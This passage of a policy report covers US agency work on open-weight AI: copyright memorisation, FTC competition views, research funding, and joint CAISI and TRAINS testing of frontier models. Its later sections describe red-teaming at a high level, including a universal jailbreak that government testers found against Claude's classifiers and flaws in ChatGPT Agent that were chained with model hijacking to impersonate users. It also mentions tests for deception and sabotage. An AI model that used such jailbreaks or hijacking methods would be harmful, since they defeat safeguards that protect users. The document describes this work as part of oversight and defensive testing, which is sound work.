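How often this would happen depends on how much models memorise. Meta cited a study that put one model's rate at about 1%. The Office replied that even 1% may not be trivial when a training dataset contains more than 200 million documents. Courts have reached different results. One judge called the claim that Meta's Llama models were themselves infringing works "nonsensical", but the plaintiffs had not alleged that the models could reproduce their books. Another judge let a claim proceed against a company that had only downloaded and used an image model trained by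 others. The Office thought this difference was right, because liability for copying the weights depends on whether the particular model has retained a substantial amount of protected expression.

That leaves a research gap that no single agency can easily fill. Machine-learning specialists can measure how much text or imagery they can extract from an open-weight model, but copyright lawyers must judge whether the extracts are substantial enough to matter. A memorisation benchmark built without lawyers might count harmless phrases and miss a recognisable cartoon character because its pose changes from image to image.

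The Office also considered arguments about public benefit and competition. Meta had argued in court that its openly released models let others build valuable and sometimes life-saving services. The Office found strong claims of public benefit on both sides, but none that would change the fair use balance beyond what it had already considered. Investors such as Andreessen Horowitz warned that compulsory licensing would favour the richest AI companies. The Office took the concern seriously but said it was a matter for antitrust agencies.

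The Copyright Office released the study as a "pre-publication version" and promised a final one soon, without substantive changes. Less than 24 hours later, the Trump administration dismissed the head of the Office, Register of Copyrights Shira Perlmutter. The study may have been the reason, but the timing alone does not prove it. The administration also fired the Librarian of Congress, Carla Hayden. HHR Art Law's *Copyright Office Releases Pre-Publication Version of Third Report on Generative AI* (2025) noted in July that the Office had still not issued a final version and that it was unclear how far the study would become Office policy. Mondaq still expected the study to have some persuasive authority in the pending lawsuits.

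### The Federal Trade Commission on open weights

The Copyright Office referred the competition question to antitrust agencies including the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which also protects consumers from unfair and deceptive business practices. On 10 July 2024, staff in the FTC's Office of Technology published *On Open-Weights Foundation Models*, a blog post concluding that open-weight models could drive innovation, reduce costs and give consumers more choice.

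The staff also saw the privacy benefit that NTIA described. In *TechFreedom Delivers Remarks at FTC's August Open Commission Meeting*, Andy Jung, a lawyer at the think tank TechFreedom, told the commissioners that the staff had pointed out that some open-weight models run on a consumer's own device. He added that the low costs and low barriers that make these models attractive also bring risks.

Two weeks after the post, the commission's chair, Lina Khan, told an audience of startups that open-weight models could lower the cost of entering the market, though she said it was "still early days" (*Remarks by Chair Lina M. Khan at Y Combinator*). According to Bloomberg Government's *FTC’s Khan Backs Open AI Models in Bid to Avoid Monopolies* (2024), she also said they could free startups from the "arbitrary whims of closed developers and cloud gatekeepers". A startup that depends on a closed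 model may have to accept a price rise or a change in the rules, but one that has downloaded the weights can keep using them or move to another cloud provider.

Khan acknowledged that this argument is limited because building a new model requires expensive computers, skilled engineers and large amounts of data, and the biggest companies have most of these. NTIA's *Competition, Innovation, Research*, a chapter of its 2024 report, compared Meta, which expected to have 350,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips by the end of that year, with leading universities, which had hundreds. NTIA thought the effect of open weights on this concentration was uncertain. Free weights make it cheaper to use and adapt a model, but startups still depend on a rich company being willing to publish the next one.

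To prove that a practice is unfair, the FTC must show that it causes substantial injury, that consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. TechFreedom (2024) argued that this test made the FTC's existing powers a better way to regulate open-weight AI than new laws such as California's proposed SB 1047. The test requires officials to weigh harms against benefits, which the six-step framework for marginal risk does not. But the FTC generally uses it against businesses, and an anonymous person who modifies a downloaded model may be impossible to find.

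The staff's findings briefly matched the rest of the government's policy. The AI Alliance, a group that promotes open AI development, welcomed the fact that the FTC's statement agreed with NTIA's report. The FTC later removed the staff's post from its website. Gizmodo's *FTC Disappears Lina Khan’s Thoughts on AI*, citing Wired, counted it among at least three AI posts from Khan's time as chair that had disappeared in the months before the article.

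The removal was odd because the Trump White House also supported open models. Douglas Farrar, the FTC's former public affairs director, told the news site TechCrunch he was "shocked" that the commission under its new chairman, Andrew Ferguson, was so out of line with the White House. TechCrunch's *FTC removes Lina Khan-era posts about AI risks and open source* also reported that the FTC had removed around 300 posts earlier in 2025, on subjects including AI and consumer protection. The FTC may have removed the post on open weights because of who published it rather than because of its content.

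The FTC continued to investigate AI companies in 2025. In January, its staff published a study of partnerships between large cloud companies and AI developers, and in September it ordered seven companies to explain how they assess the effects of companion chatbots on children. Both inquiries used the FTC's legal power to demand information from companies, whereas CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements. A test may show that a chatbot can give harmful advice, but the company's records can show how many children use it and what the company already knew.

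Without the FTC staff's post, the competition case for open weights comes mainly from companies with an interest in it. An industry letter that Microsoft (2026) published in August argued that open weights create rivalry in cloud services, chips and applications as well as among model developers, and that they protect customers from dependence on one supplier. The FTC's staff had made a very similar argument. But Microsoft sells cloud services to customers who run such models, so a policymaker would want a competition agency to check whether prices had fallen or customers had switched suppliers.

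### Where the findings go

CAISI could measure how well a model finds software flaws and still not know whether water companies use the vulnerable software, whether the model's weights contain copyrighted novels, or whether restricting the model would leave small firms with a single supplier. The infrastructure agencies, the Copyright Office and the FTC have the expertise to answer those questions, though the infrastructure agencies have so far answered only part of theirs.

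The agencies' findings go to different people. The infrastructure assessments went to Homeland Security, which turned them into advice for owners and operators. The Copyright Office advises Congress, and judges may consult its work. The FTC uses what it learns to bring cases. None of these findings regularly reach the officials who decide policy on open-weight and closed models. NTIA wanted the government to consult copyright scholars before restricting any model, and accepted that intellectual property would affect whether and how far to restrict models. But it wrote that such considerations were "not the principal focus" of its report, and it did not make anyone responsible for raising them.

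In the European Union, a copyright question about training is also a question about compliance with the AI Act. Article 53 of the Act requires model providers to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including the right of copyright owners to opt out of certain uses of their works. Disputes continue over how the opt-out should work.

In the United States, the agencies sometimes exchange views without such a link. The FTC sent comments to the Copyright Office, which quoted them when it left competition questions to the antitrust agencies. This division of labour was sensible, but it did not oblige the FTC to study how licensing costs affect developers of open-weight models. As a member of the Super Intelligence Force, the FTC's chairman can raise competition there, but that does not guarantee that anyone will commission a study or keep it available after a change of leadership.

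A formal route would also have drawbacks. Agencies that enforce the law need some independence from the White House, and officials who must clear every finding with a central body may publish less. A lighter rule would require anyone who proposes restricting open weights to ask these agencies for their evidence and publish the replies. The agencies could then disagree in public, and a later administration would find it harder to remove the record.

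## Who funds the research that fills the gaps?

An agency that finds a research gap often cannot fund the work to fill it. The Copyright Office can see that nobody knows how much copyrighted text open-weight models retain, but it does not fund machine-learning research. An agency with a research budget would have to take up the question, and none is required to do so.

An agency with its own laboratories also has to wait for money. It writes the project into its budget request, which its department and then the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the president's budget office, can cut. The president sends a budget to Congress, which decides what each agency gets. The agency needs that decision before it can pay its own scientists or invite others to compete for grants. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) shows that in mid-2026 NIST, CAISI's parent agency, was spending that year's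 money while Congress considered the 2027 budget and the administration worked on the one for 2028. The 2028 fiscal year starts in October 2027. If CAISI noticed a gap in June 2026, it would normally have to wait at least 15 months for new money, long enough for developers to release several generations of models.

### The bodies that coordinate research budgets

Three White House bodies try to align the agencies' research plans. According to NITRD's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026), the National Science and Technology Council (NSTC) coordinates science policy across the executive branch and prepares strategies that several agencies share. OSTP, the White House science office, manages the council and helps OMB review research budgets. The NITRD programme, which grew out of a 1991 law, coordinates computing research. It divides federal spending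 on that research into 12 areas, including AI, and reports the totals to Congress every year.

None of the coordinating bodies controls another agency's appropriation. OSTP has a budget of about $8 million and 33 staff positions, according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026). It has the most influence when it works with OMB, which can change agencies' budget requests. In September 2025, the two offices sent agency heads a joint memo that set five priorities for 2027 research spending (White House, 2025). AI and quantum technology came first, and the others were energy, national security, health and biotechnology, and space. Congress can still fund other priorities.

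NITRD reports how much each agency planned to spend on AI research. The figures in the table include both spending on AI itself and the AI share of spending on other computing research.

| AI research, in millions of dollars | 2025 (estimate) | 2026 (request) |
|---|---|---|
| National Institutes of Health | 1,265 | 748 |
| National Science Foundation | 890 | 517 |
| Department of Defense | 855 | 636 |
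| Department of Energy, with NNSA | 646 | 531 |
| NIST | 56 | 54 |
| Department of Homeland Security | 42 | 44 |
| Treasury | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| All agencies | 4,191 | 2,823 |

The total request was about a third lower than the 2025 estimate. ASME's *Trump Administration FY 2027 Budget Request Reiterates Proposals for Research Cuts* reports that Congress largely preserved core research funding, despite the administration's proposed cuts, when it finished the 2026 budget at the end of January. NITRD published its figures in May, too late to inform that decision.

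A more basic weakness of the figures is that they don't give an amount for the security of AI systems, evaluation methods, or access to open-weight models, though NITRD lists all three among its priorities for AI research. An NIH project on using AI to read X-rays and one on whether chatbots help novices grow viruses would both count as AI research. The FTC and the Copyright Office also aren't on NITRD's list of participating agencies, so they have no obvious way to raise their research questions there.

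A national strategy could set priorities among these questions. The Biden administration last updated the National AI Research and Development Strategic Plan in 2023. In April 2025, NITRD asked the public on OSTP's behalf how to rewrite it, and NITRD's *Comments received in Response To Request for Information* (2025) said the new plan would cover three to five years. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 then assigned OSTP to publish the rewritten plan, according to Curl's online catalogue of the Action Plan's assignments. The new strategic plan does not appear to have come out by late 2026.

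A broader White House technology strategy, released in August 2026, left open-weight AI off its list of critical technologies, according to The Next Web's *White House tech strategy leaves open-weight AI off its critical list*. The omission may not mean much, because the White House described the list as illustrative and promised a more detailed plan for AI.

### How to rank the gaps

Funders don't have enough money to fill every gap, so they have to compare quite different kinds of research. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) tried to do this in *Expert Survey* for technical work on making AI reliable and secure. They divided the field into 105 research areas and invited 515 researchers to rate the ones they knew. Between December 2024 and March 2025, 53 of them rated about five areas each.

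The respondents rated their agreement with two statements about each area from 1 to 5. The first, on importance, was that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI causing more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage. The second, on tractability, was that about $10 million more over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two average ratings to get a "promise" score out of 25.

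Respondents gave the highest score, 21.25, to forecasting which abilities appear as models grow. They ranked tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers next (20.22), followed by tests for deception and related behaviour (20.19), monitoring of AI agents (19.70) and tests of cyber capabilities (19.13). The Energy Department's unfunded FASST plan would have suited the forecasting work well. But one respondent worried that the same research could help developers build more dangerous models.

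Some areas scored high on importance but low on tractability. The gap was widest for controlling access to models and hardening the interfaces through which people use them, which scored 4.75 for importance and 2.75 for tractability. Securing the software supply chain, protecting model weights from theft and understanding how language models reason also seemed too hard to tackle with $10 million. O'Brien and colleagues suggested larger, multi-year programmes for these problems. Protecting weights from theft doesn't help once they are public, but detecting modified models and poisoned data, another hard area, matters a great deal to people who download open models.

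The exact order of the areas means little because so few people rated each one. Only three rated tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. If one of them had rated that area a single point lower for importance, its score would have fallen to 18.8 and its rank from second to fifth. Two of the 15 areas that O'Brien and colleagues listed as most promising also scored below the minimum of 4 they had set for tractability. The broader preference for evaluation and monitoring over theory is more believable because it recurs across many areas.

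Of the 43 survey respondents who described themselves, 84% specialised in machine learning or computer science, and only one worked mainly for a government. The respondents could judge whether a test was feasible, but most probably knew less than a weapons specialist about which test would be useful. An agency could reuse the survey's two questions, asking machine-learning researchers to rate tractability and sector specialists to rate importance.

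The score leaves out who is already paying for the work, which a funder would also want to know. O'Brien and colleagues gave a good reason to spend public money on research that uncovers models' hidden abilities. Developers have less reason to fund it themselves, because a developer may gain from understating what its model can do if a high result would bring regulation.

### Shared computers and open models

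Some funding lets researchers choose their own questions. The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which the National Science Foundation (NSF) launched as a pilot in January 2024, offers them computing time, data, models and training. Its private partners include Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI. By August 2026, 13 federal agencies and 28 private contributors had supplied resources, according to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026).

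This matters to the open ecosystem because a university can download an open-weight model for free but may lack the machines to retrain it or test it thoroughly. NSF said the pilot had supported more than 800 projects by September 2026, but did not say how many studied the risks of AI.

The pilot was due to expire in January 2026. In September, NSF set up an operations centre, led by the San Diego Supercomputer Center with the Texas Advanced Computing Center, to turn it into a lasting service. Granted AI's *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent*, a post on a commercial grants site, put the award at $35 million. The title overstates NAIRR's status. MeriTalk reported the same month that NAIRR still had no permanent status in law, although a bipartisan group of senators had reintroduced a bill to grant it. Until Congress passes such a bill, NAIRR depends on NSF's yearly budget and on companies that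 can stop contributing.

NSF has also paid for open models. In August 2025, it and Nvidia announced $152 million, including $75 million from NSF, for the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, to build fully open models for science. The developers of a fully open model publish its training data and code as well as its weights. Researchers could use the data and code, but not the weights alone, to retrain a model and test Homeland Security's proposal to keep sensitive biological data away from developers.

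### The Genesis Mission

The largest cross-agency programme is the Energy Department's Genesis Mission, which aims to double the productivity of American research within a decade by connecting AI systems to supercomputers, laboratories and scientific data. The order that created it made the Energy Secretary responsible for the work inside his department (White House, 2025). The president's science adviser leads the mission overall and coordinates the other agencies through the NSTC.

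The order gives the science adviser no power over other agencies' budgets. The Institute for Law & AI noted that it does not require anyone to build the system beyond the Energy Department, so the rest depends on Congress, other agencies and private partners. FedScoop's *NASA, DOD and others join Energy Department-led Genesis Mission* (2026) reported in July that 20 federal agencies had joined and committed a combined total of more than $5 billion. The Defense Department alone expected to commit over $200 million in 2026 and more than $1.3 billion in 2027. On 22 July, the Department of Energy (2026) also announced over $800 million in commitments from the mission's consortium partners.

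Some of this may be older spending under a new label, as Lockwood claimed about the Energy Department's money. But Genesis shows that agencies will coordinate their spending without a central budget when the president backs a project and each agency gains from it.

Few of the gaps in the previous sections offer agencies the same reward. *Trump executive order launches AI Genesis Mission*, from Tech Policy Press, lists the order's six priority fields as advanced manufacturing, biotechnology, critical materials, nuclear energy, quantum science and semiconductors. The challenges that agencies added in July include designing weapons components with AI agents and searching decades of space data. Research on the dangers of AI models could use the same computers, but someone would have to make it a priority.

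### Grant money for finding software flaws

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), used a quicker route than the yearly budget. In section 2(e), Trump gave the director of the Office of Management and Budget 30 days to determine whether any federal grant programmes had "available and relevant funding" for applicants developing advanced AI vulnerability detection. The director had to work with the National Cyber Director and the head of CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency.

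The gap is a reasonable choice, because the low marginal risk that Kapoor and colleagues found in 2024 depended on defenders having better tools. Searching existing programmes for money can also take weeks, while a new appropriation takes more than a year. But the search only finds money that Congress has already provided for a related purpose, and funding new applicants may leave less for others.

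The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the whole order relies on existing appropriations and that it is unclear how agencies would pay for its new tasks. One of these is a Treasury-led clearinghouse where government and industry are to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes. The Treasury had not specifically requested funding for it in the 2027 budget.

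### Has the money followed the gaps?

Model testing is the clearest example of funding directed at a research gap. For 2027 the administration requested $16 million more for CAISI, which would bring its budget to $27 million, according to the House Science Committee. About $11 million of the increase would go towards evaluating American and foreign AI systems for capabilities, vulnerabilities and national security threats, which the survey's respondents would probably support. The same request would cut the biotechnology measurement and standards budget at NIST, CAISI's parent agency, by $19 million, to $38 million. CAISI could therefore test more models for biological dangers even as NIST reduced its own work on biotechnology.

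University research faces deeper cuts. The administration asked for $4.0 billion for NSF in 2027, down from $8.75 billion, and NSF expected that it would then fund 7% of competitive proposals instead of 18%. NSF also began a mass termination of existing grants in April 2025, after the Department of Government Efficiency judged them too focused on diversity. Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure* (2026) noted that deepfake detection was among the topics affected. This was an odd choice, because Kapoor and colleagues had found considerable marginal risk in fake sexual images.

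Cloud laboratories are a clearer example of money going to another priority. Homeland Security's weapons office had wanted more oversight of them. The Wilson Center reported that NSF and philanthropic donors were putting $400 million into a national network of these laboratories. It found no public sign that the government had set up the system proposed in the AI Action Plan to let makers of synthetic DNA warn each other about suspicious customers. Some of that work may be secret, and the new laboratories may have their own security checks. But the government has announced a large budget for building the laboratories and no comparable budget for preventing their misuse.

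Cost does not explain the difference. Giving $10 million to each of the survey's 15 most promising areas would cost $150 million over two years, the same amount Congress gave the Energy Department to prepare scientific data for AI. At $75 million a year, it would be less than 3% of the $2.8 billion that agencies requested for AI research in 2026. The respondents expected such sums to produce measurable progress but not solutions, and they might have been optimistic about their own fields. The money would also have to attract skilled people, and AI companies can pay them far more than universities or federal laboratories can.

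## How do agencies test frontier models together?

In the US, CAISI deals with the developers and brings in experts from other agencies, an arrangement the government built between 2024 and May 2026. An agency cannot test a closed model before release unless the developer gives it access. If agencies asked separately, the developer would have to negotiate with each one, and the agencies might run the same tests.

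### The division of labour in 2024

President Biden assigned the testing work in the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (24 October 2024). He separated unclassified tests from classified ones, which can draw on secret information about weapons and threats.

| Risk | Unclassified tests | Classified tests |
|---|---|---|
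| Cyberattacks | CAISI | NSA |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Department of Energy, mainly through NNSA | Department of Energy, mainly through NNSA |
| Chemical and biological weapons | CAISI | No single lead: Energy, Homeland Security and CAISI to plan them together |
| Models acting on their own | CAISI | None named |

CAISI was also the developers' main point of contact. If any agency found that a model could seriously harm the public, CAISI was to pass the finding to the developer and recommend ways to reduce the risk. Other agencies had to send CAISI the results of their own tests within 30 days, as far as secrecy rules allowed. They could still test a model without going through CAISI if they were thinking of buying it.

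The nuclear instructions were the most detailed. NNSA was to build secure testing facilities, work out how to move both closed and open-weight models into them, and finish a first evaluation within 30 days of receiving a model. It had to test each model as supplied and, where appropriate, after fine-tuning. Testing after fine-tuning gives a better idea of what a skilled attacker could get the model to do.

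Plans for classified chemical and biological tests were less advanced. The three agencies had 210 days just to write a roadmap. They had to consider, among other problems, how to keep anyone from mistaking the tests for weapons development, since checking whether a model's instructions for growing a pathogen work can look to outsiders like an attempt to obtain the pathogen.

All the deadlines for this testing work fell after Biden left office. The memorandum stayed in force until June 2026, when Trump replaced it with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) called the older memorandum outdated and said it had burdened AI adoption with "ideological mandates".

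The 2024 division of labour is therefore no longer presidential policy. Trump's memorandum does not mention CAISI or the Commerce Department, and it does not require agencies to share results within 30 days. CAISI remained the developers' point of contact because Commerce Secretary Lutnick had also given it that role in 2025. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House had added a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities by August 2026.

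### The TRAINS Taskforce

CAISI launched the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce on 20 November 2024, four weeks after Biden's memorandum, and chairs it. The first members from outside the Commerce Department were:

- the Department of Defense, including the NSA and the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which promotes the use of AI in the armed forces
- the Department of Energy and ten of its national laboratories, which the Department of Energy listed as Argonne, Brookhaven, Idaho, Lawrence Berkeley, Lawrence Livermore, Los Alamos, Oak Ridge, Pacific Northwest, Sandia and Savannah River
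- the Department of Homeland Security, including CISA
- the National Institutes of Health.

The taskforce covers fields from nuclear security to conventional military capabilities. Its members develop new tests and benchmarks, assess national security risks together and hold joint red-teaming exercises. In a biological test, for example, an NIH scientist might write the questions and an Energy Department laboratory might check whether the model's answers would work.

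By May 2026, NIST reported participants from more than 10 agencies but did not name the new ones. The founding members did not include the Copyright Office or the FTC, which is understandable for a national security group. But the main forum for testing frontier models therefore began without anyone responsible for copyright or competition.

The public description of TRAINS does not mention a budget, a way to settle disagreements, or any power for CAISI to make other agencies lend it staff. The 2024 memorandum required agencies to share their results, but since its repeal CAISI has probably had to rely more on their goodwill, unless the agencies have unpublished agreements.

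### The agreements with developers

CAISI's first partners, in 2024, were OpenAI and Anthropic. On 5 May 2026, NIST announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said CAISI had renegotiated its 2024 agreements to match Lutnick's instructions and the administration's AI Action Plan. In Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, a spokesperson said the partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs" (memoranda of understanding).

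The voluntary agreements let the government test models before and after release, do research with the developers, and run tests in classified settings. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* concluded that every major American frontier lab was now taking part, but Meta was not among the companies named.

NIST's announcement leaves out the terms that would show how strong the agreements are. It does not say how early a developer must hand over a model, how long the testers can keep it, whether the developer can refuse a particular test, or what happens if the developer releases a model despite a serious finding.

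The agreements survived a dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department. In March 2026, the department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to loosen its limits on autonomous weapons, according to Tom's Hardware. Two lawsuits were still unresolved when NIST announced the renegotiated agreement. Having a civilian office as the point of contact may have helped the agreements survive, although the Defense Department also belongs to TRAINS.

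The dispute also affected CAISI somewhat. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, lost his job as its director after four days. The Washington Post, as cited by Tom's Hardware, reported that White House officials were worried about his ties to Anthropic. CAISI also had no permanent legal basis, because Congress had not passed any of the bills that would give it one.

### An evaluation from start to finish

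The best public account of an evaluation covers an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 22 October 2024. CAISI tested it with its British counterpart, the AI Safety Institute, now called the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). They published their results one day before the TRAINS taskforce launched, so the account describes how CAISI tests a model but not how the taskforce's agencies share the work. Later sources fill only some of the gaps.

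**Access.** Anthropic gave both institutes a version of the model for a "limited period" before its release, according to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. In later evaluations, developers have often supplied models with reduced or removed safeguards. A model that refuses a question about explosives may still be capable of answering it, so testers need the unprotected version to measure the model's knowledge and the protected one to see whether the safeguards work.

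Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes fuller access. The company gave government testers versions of its models ranging from unprotected to fully protected, along with the design of its safeguards and a record of known weaknesses. The testers could develop an attack on an unprotected model and then refine it against stronger defences. The number of other agencies whose staff get this kind of access is not public.

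CAISI evaluated Claude 3.5 Sonnet mainly with public tests. In biology, it used part of LAB-Bench, whose public version has 1,967 multiple-choice questions on practical research tasks, with scores from doctoral-level experts for comparison. In cybersecurity, it used 40 public challenges. UK AISI used 47 challenges and kept 32 of them private.

Experts from the sector agencies can now help design such tests, but there is no public record of which agency designed which test. CAISI has also sought help outside government. In March 2025, NIST (2025) sought contractors to build tests of how well models can write software and do AI research, including whether they could sabotage that work or deceive their users. DualChem, the chemistry benchmark, came from a similar partnership with a company.

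According to the technical report by US AISI (now CAISI) and UK AISI (2024), staff first ran a small set of practice tasks. They read the results by hand to find problems that might hide the model's abilities, then adjusted the instructions and software before running the full tests.

In many tests, the model worked as an agent, taking a series of actions towards a goal. The testers' software sent it descriptions of the task and the available tools, along with a record of what it had done so far. The model replied with its reasoning and a proposed action. The software carried out that action on an isolated virtual computer, added the result to the record and sent everything back to the model. This continued until the model succeeded or ran out of steps or time.

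The institutes ran the same tests on three models that were already available, which gave a rough indication of marginal risk. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 13 of CAISI's 40 cybersecurity challenges (32.5%), while the best of the other models solved 14 (35%). The institutes calculated the standard error, a measure of uncertainty, by dividing the standard deviation of the task scores by the square root of the number of tasks. It is about 7 percentage points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score, so the 2.5-point difference is weak evidence that the models differ in ability.

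The biology tests show why experts in the field should help design an evaluation. Without extra software, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored well below human experts in every category except reading tables from research papers. When CAISI gave it the kind of software biologists use, the model beat the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences. A tester who didn't know about that software would have underestimated the model. The institutes also spent much less on each task than a human expert would have cost, so a user with more money and time might have got better results.

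Much less information is public about classified tests. NIST says the 2026 agreements support them, but the models tested, the agencies involved and the results are undisclosed. Secrecy also makes testing harder, because an agency may not want to reveal its questions and a developer may not want to reveal its model. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that CAISI began working with the non-profit OpenMined in March 2026 on ways to test AI systems while keeping data confidential.

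The institutes gave Anthropic their first findings before it released the model. One was that publicly known jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards) usually worked. NIST's summary does not mention any changes Anthropic made in response. In later evaluations, experts from other agencies have given feedback through TRAINS, but neither their feedback nor any requirement that the developer respond to it is public.

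NIST published a summary and a detailed technical report four weeks after the release. UK AISI withheld its biology findings. The institutes warned readers not to treat the results as a sign that the model was safe or suitable for release, because they had tested only a few kinds of ability for a short time. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) published a similar technical report on OpenAI's o1 model that December.

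### A different route for open-weight models

CAISI doesn't need an agreement to test a model whose weights are public, and several agencies can each run a copy, even on a classified network. They also test the same weights an attacker would have. In October and November 2024, CAISI and the British and Singaporean institutes tried out joint testing on Llama 3.1 405B, one of Meta's open-weight models. According to NIST, their experts met every week and used ordinary benchmarks, including one in 14 languages, because the aim was to learn how to work together rather than to discover anything new about the model.

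Without an agreement, the developer does not provide computers, explain how the model works or supply a version without safeguards. The largest models need expensive hardware and careful configuration.

NIST's notice *AI Model Hosting and Inference* (24 February 2026) asked which companies could host open-weight models for CAISI. The agency wanted the host to have new models running within a few business days of release and to check that each one worked correctly, because a badly configured model may fail tasks it could otherwise do and so look safer than it is. The host also had to delete CAISI's questions and the model's answers, because they might leak and reveal what the government was worried about.

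Two weeks later, NIST added three requirements in a revised notice, NIST's *AI Model Hosting and Inference* (2026):

- **Unfiltered access.** A host normally puts a user's text into the conversation format that the model learned in training. CAISI wanted to be able to send text without that format, which lets testers try inputs that an ordinary chat service would not allow.
- **Direct use of the processors.** CAISI wanted to run any program it chose on the host's graphics chips. It could use them to fine-tune a model and see whether its safeguards survived.
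- **Security.** The host had to meet federal security standards and keep all its equipment and data in the United States. This matters for a Chinese model, because testing it through the developer's own service could send the questions to China.

NIST expected to award a contract by the end of June 2026, but the notices were only market research and do not prove that CAISI got the service.

A developer that plans to publish a model's weights could let CAISI test the model first under a voluntary agreement. Testing before release would be especially valuable because the developer can't recall the weights afterwards. CAISI needs to host published models itself mainly for developers that don't offer early testing, including foreign ones.

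### Has joint testing changed any models?

CAISI had done more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, but that count appears to include tests done both before and after models were released. NIST didn't say how many of the evaluations involved other agencies or led a developer to make changes.

Better evidence comes from two company posts published on 12 September 2025. Anthropic wrote that CAISI and UK AISI had tested several versions of the classifiers protecting Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before it deployed those models. The government testers found a universal jailbreak, a single method that worked for many harmful requests. Anthropic redesigned its safeguards in response, rather than just blocking that method.

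This substantial change resulted from government testing. But Anthropic said the testers found weaknesses both before and after deployment, and it didn't say when they found this one. The post therefore doesn't prove that the jailbreak led Anthropic to change a model before release.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) described two flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user. Early access helped CAISI's staff understand the system, but they attacked the version that was already public. The flaws could have let a skilled attacker control the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites.

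CAISI's staff first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker because OpenAI's other protections blocked them. Then they combined the flaws with an attack that hijacks the AI model itself, which worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. A specialist in ordinary computer security might have stopped at the first conclusion, so the case supports combining different kinds of expertise, though here one CAISI team had all the expertise it needed.

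The clearest evidence of changes before a release comes from UK AISI's work with OpenAI. Starting in May 2025, UK AISI attacked prototypes of OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, and OpenAI strengthened them between rounds of testing. This continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. UK AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed reports and judged that the safeguards had become substantially stronger.

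Both companies had an interest in presenting the work as a success. NIST later cited their posts as describing "concrete security improvements", so its statement is not independent confirmation. OpenAI is also the source for the account of UK AISI's opinion.

Neither company mentioned TRAINS or any American agency besides CAISI, so there is better public evidence that CAISI's testing helps than that coordination between agencies does. NNSA's work on the nuclear classifier is the best example of a sector agency changing an AI company's safeguards, but according to public accounts, NNSA worked directly with Anthropic rather than through the taskforce.

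None of these sources describes a company delaying or cancelling a release because of CAISI's tests. That may have happened in secret, or developers may have fixed problems without needing a delay. CAISI could make its influence easier to judge, without revealing dangerous details, by publishing a short record after each release of when it got access, which agencies took part and whether the developer changed anything. Biden's memorandum required CAISI to report annually to the president and other agencies on whether the models it assessed needed fixes and how well those fixes worked, but didn't require it to publish the report.

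## Should a civilian or a security agency lead?

Until June 2026, CAISI, a civilian body in the Commerce Department, led the American government's testing of frontier models. It dealt with the developers and borrowed experts from the security agencies. That month President Trump assigned the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to measure how well new models can hack, and White House officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments. There are good arguments for both civilian and security leadership, and events over the next six months tested some of them.

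### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed the order on 2 June. Models that can carry out cyberattacks, such as Anthropic's Mythos, had unsettled his administration's hands-off approach to AI, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story reprinted by Hindustan Times.

In section 3, the White House gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to develop a classified process for benchmarking models' cyber capabilities, with a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The three agencies also had to design a voluntary framework through which developers can learn whether a model still under development passes the threshold, give the government early access, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners". These partners get the model before everyone else to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

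| Task under the order | Responsible | Consulted |
|---|---|---|
| Develop the classified benchmark and the voluntary framework | Treasury, NSA, CISA | National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, NIST |
| Determine what is a covered frontier model | Director of the NSA | National Cyber Director, science adviser, CISA, others in the Defense Department |
| Form the clearinghouse for software flaws | Treasury | National Cyber Director, NSA, CISA |

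The order does not mention CAISI. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, can comment on the benchmark, but the NSA director does not have to consult NIST when making the determination.

The wording leaves some doubt about whether the NSA director should set the threshold, judge each model against it, or do both. In *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order*, Rosen and O'Brien of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, took it to mean judging each model. The Congressional Research Service found it unclear which organisations should do technical work such as developing the benchmark. It listed the NSA as the lead for the benchmark, although the order makes three agencies jointly responsible.

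### Memorandum 11

Three days later Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, on the use of AI by the armed forces, the intelligence agencies and other bodies with a national security role. It replaced Biden's memorandum of October 2024, so CAISI lost the presidential instructions that had put it in charge of unclassified tests.

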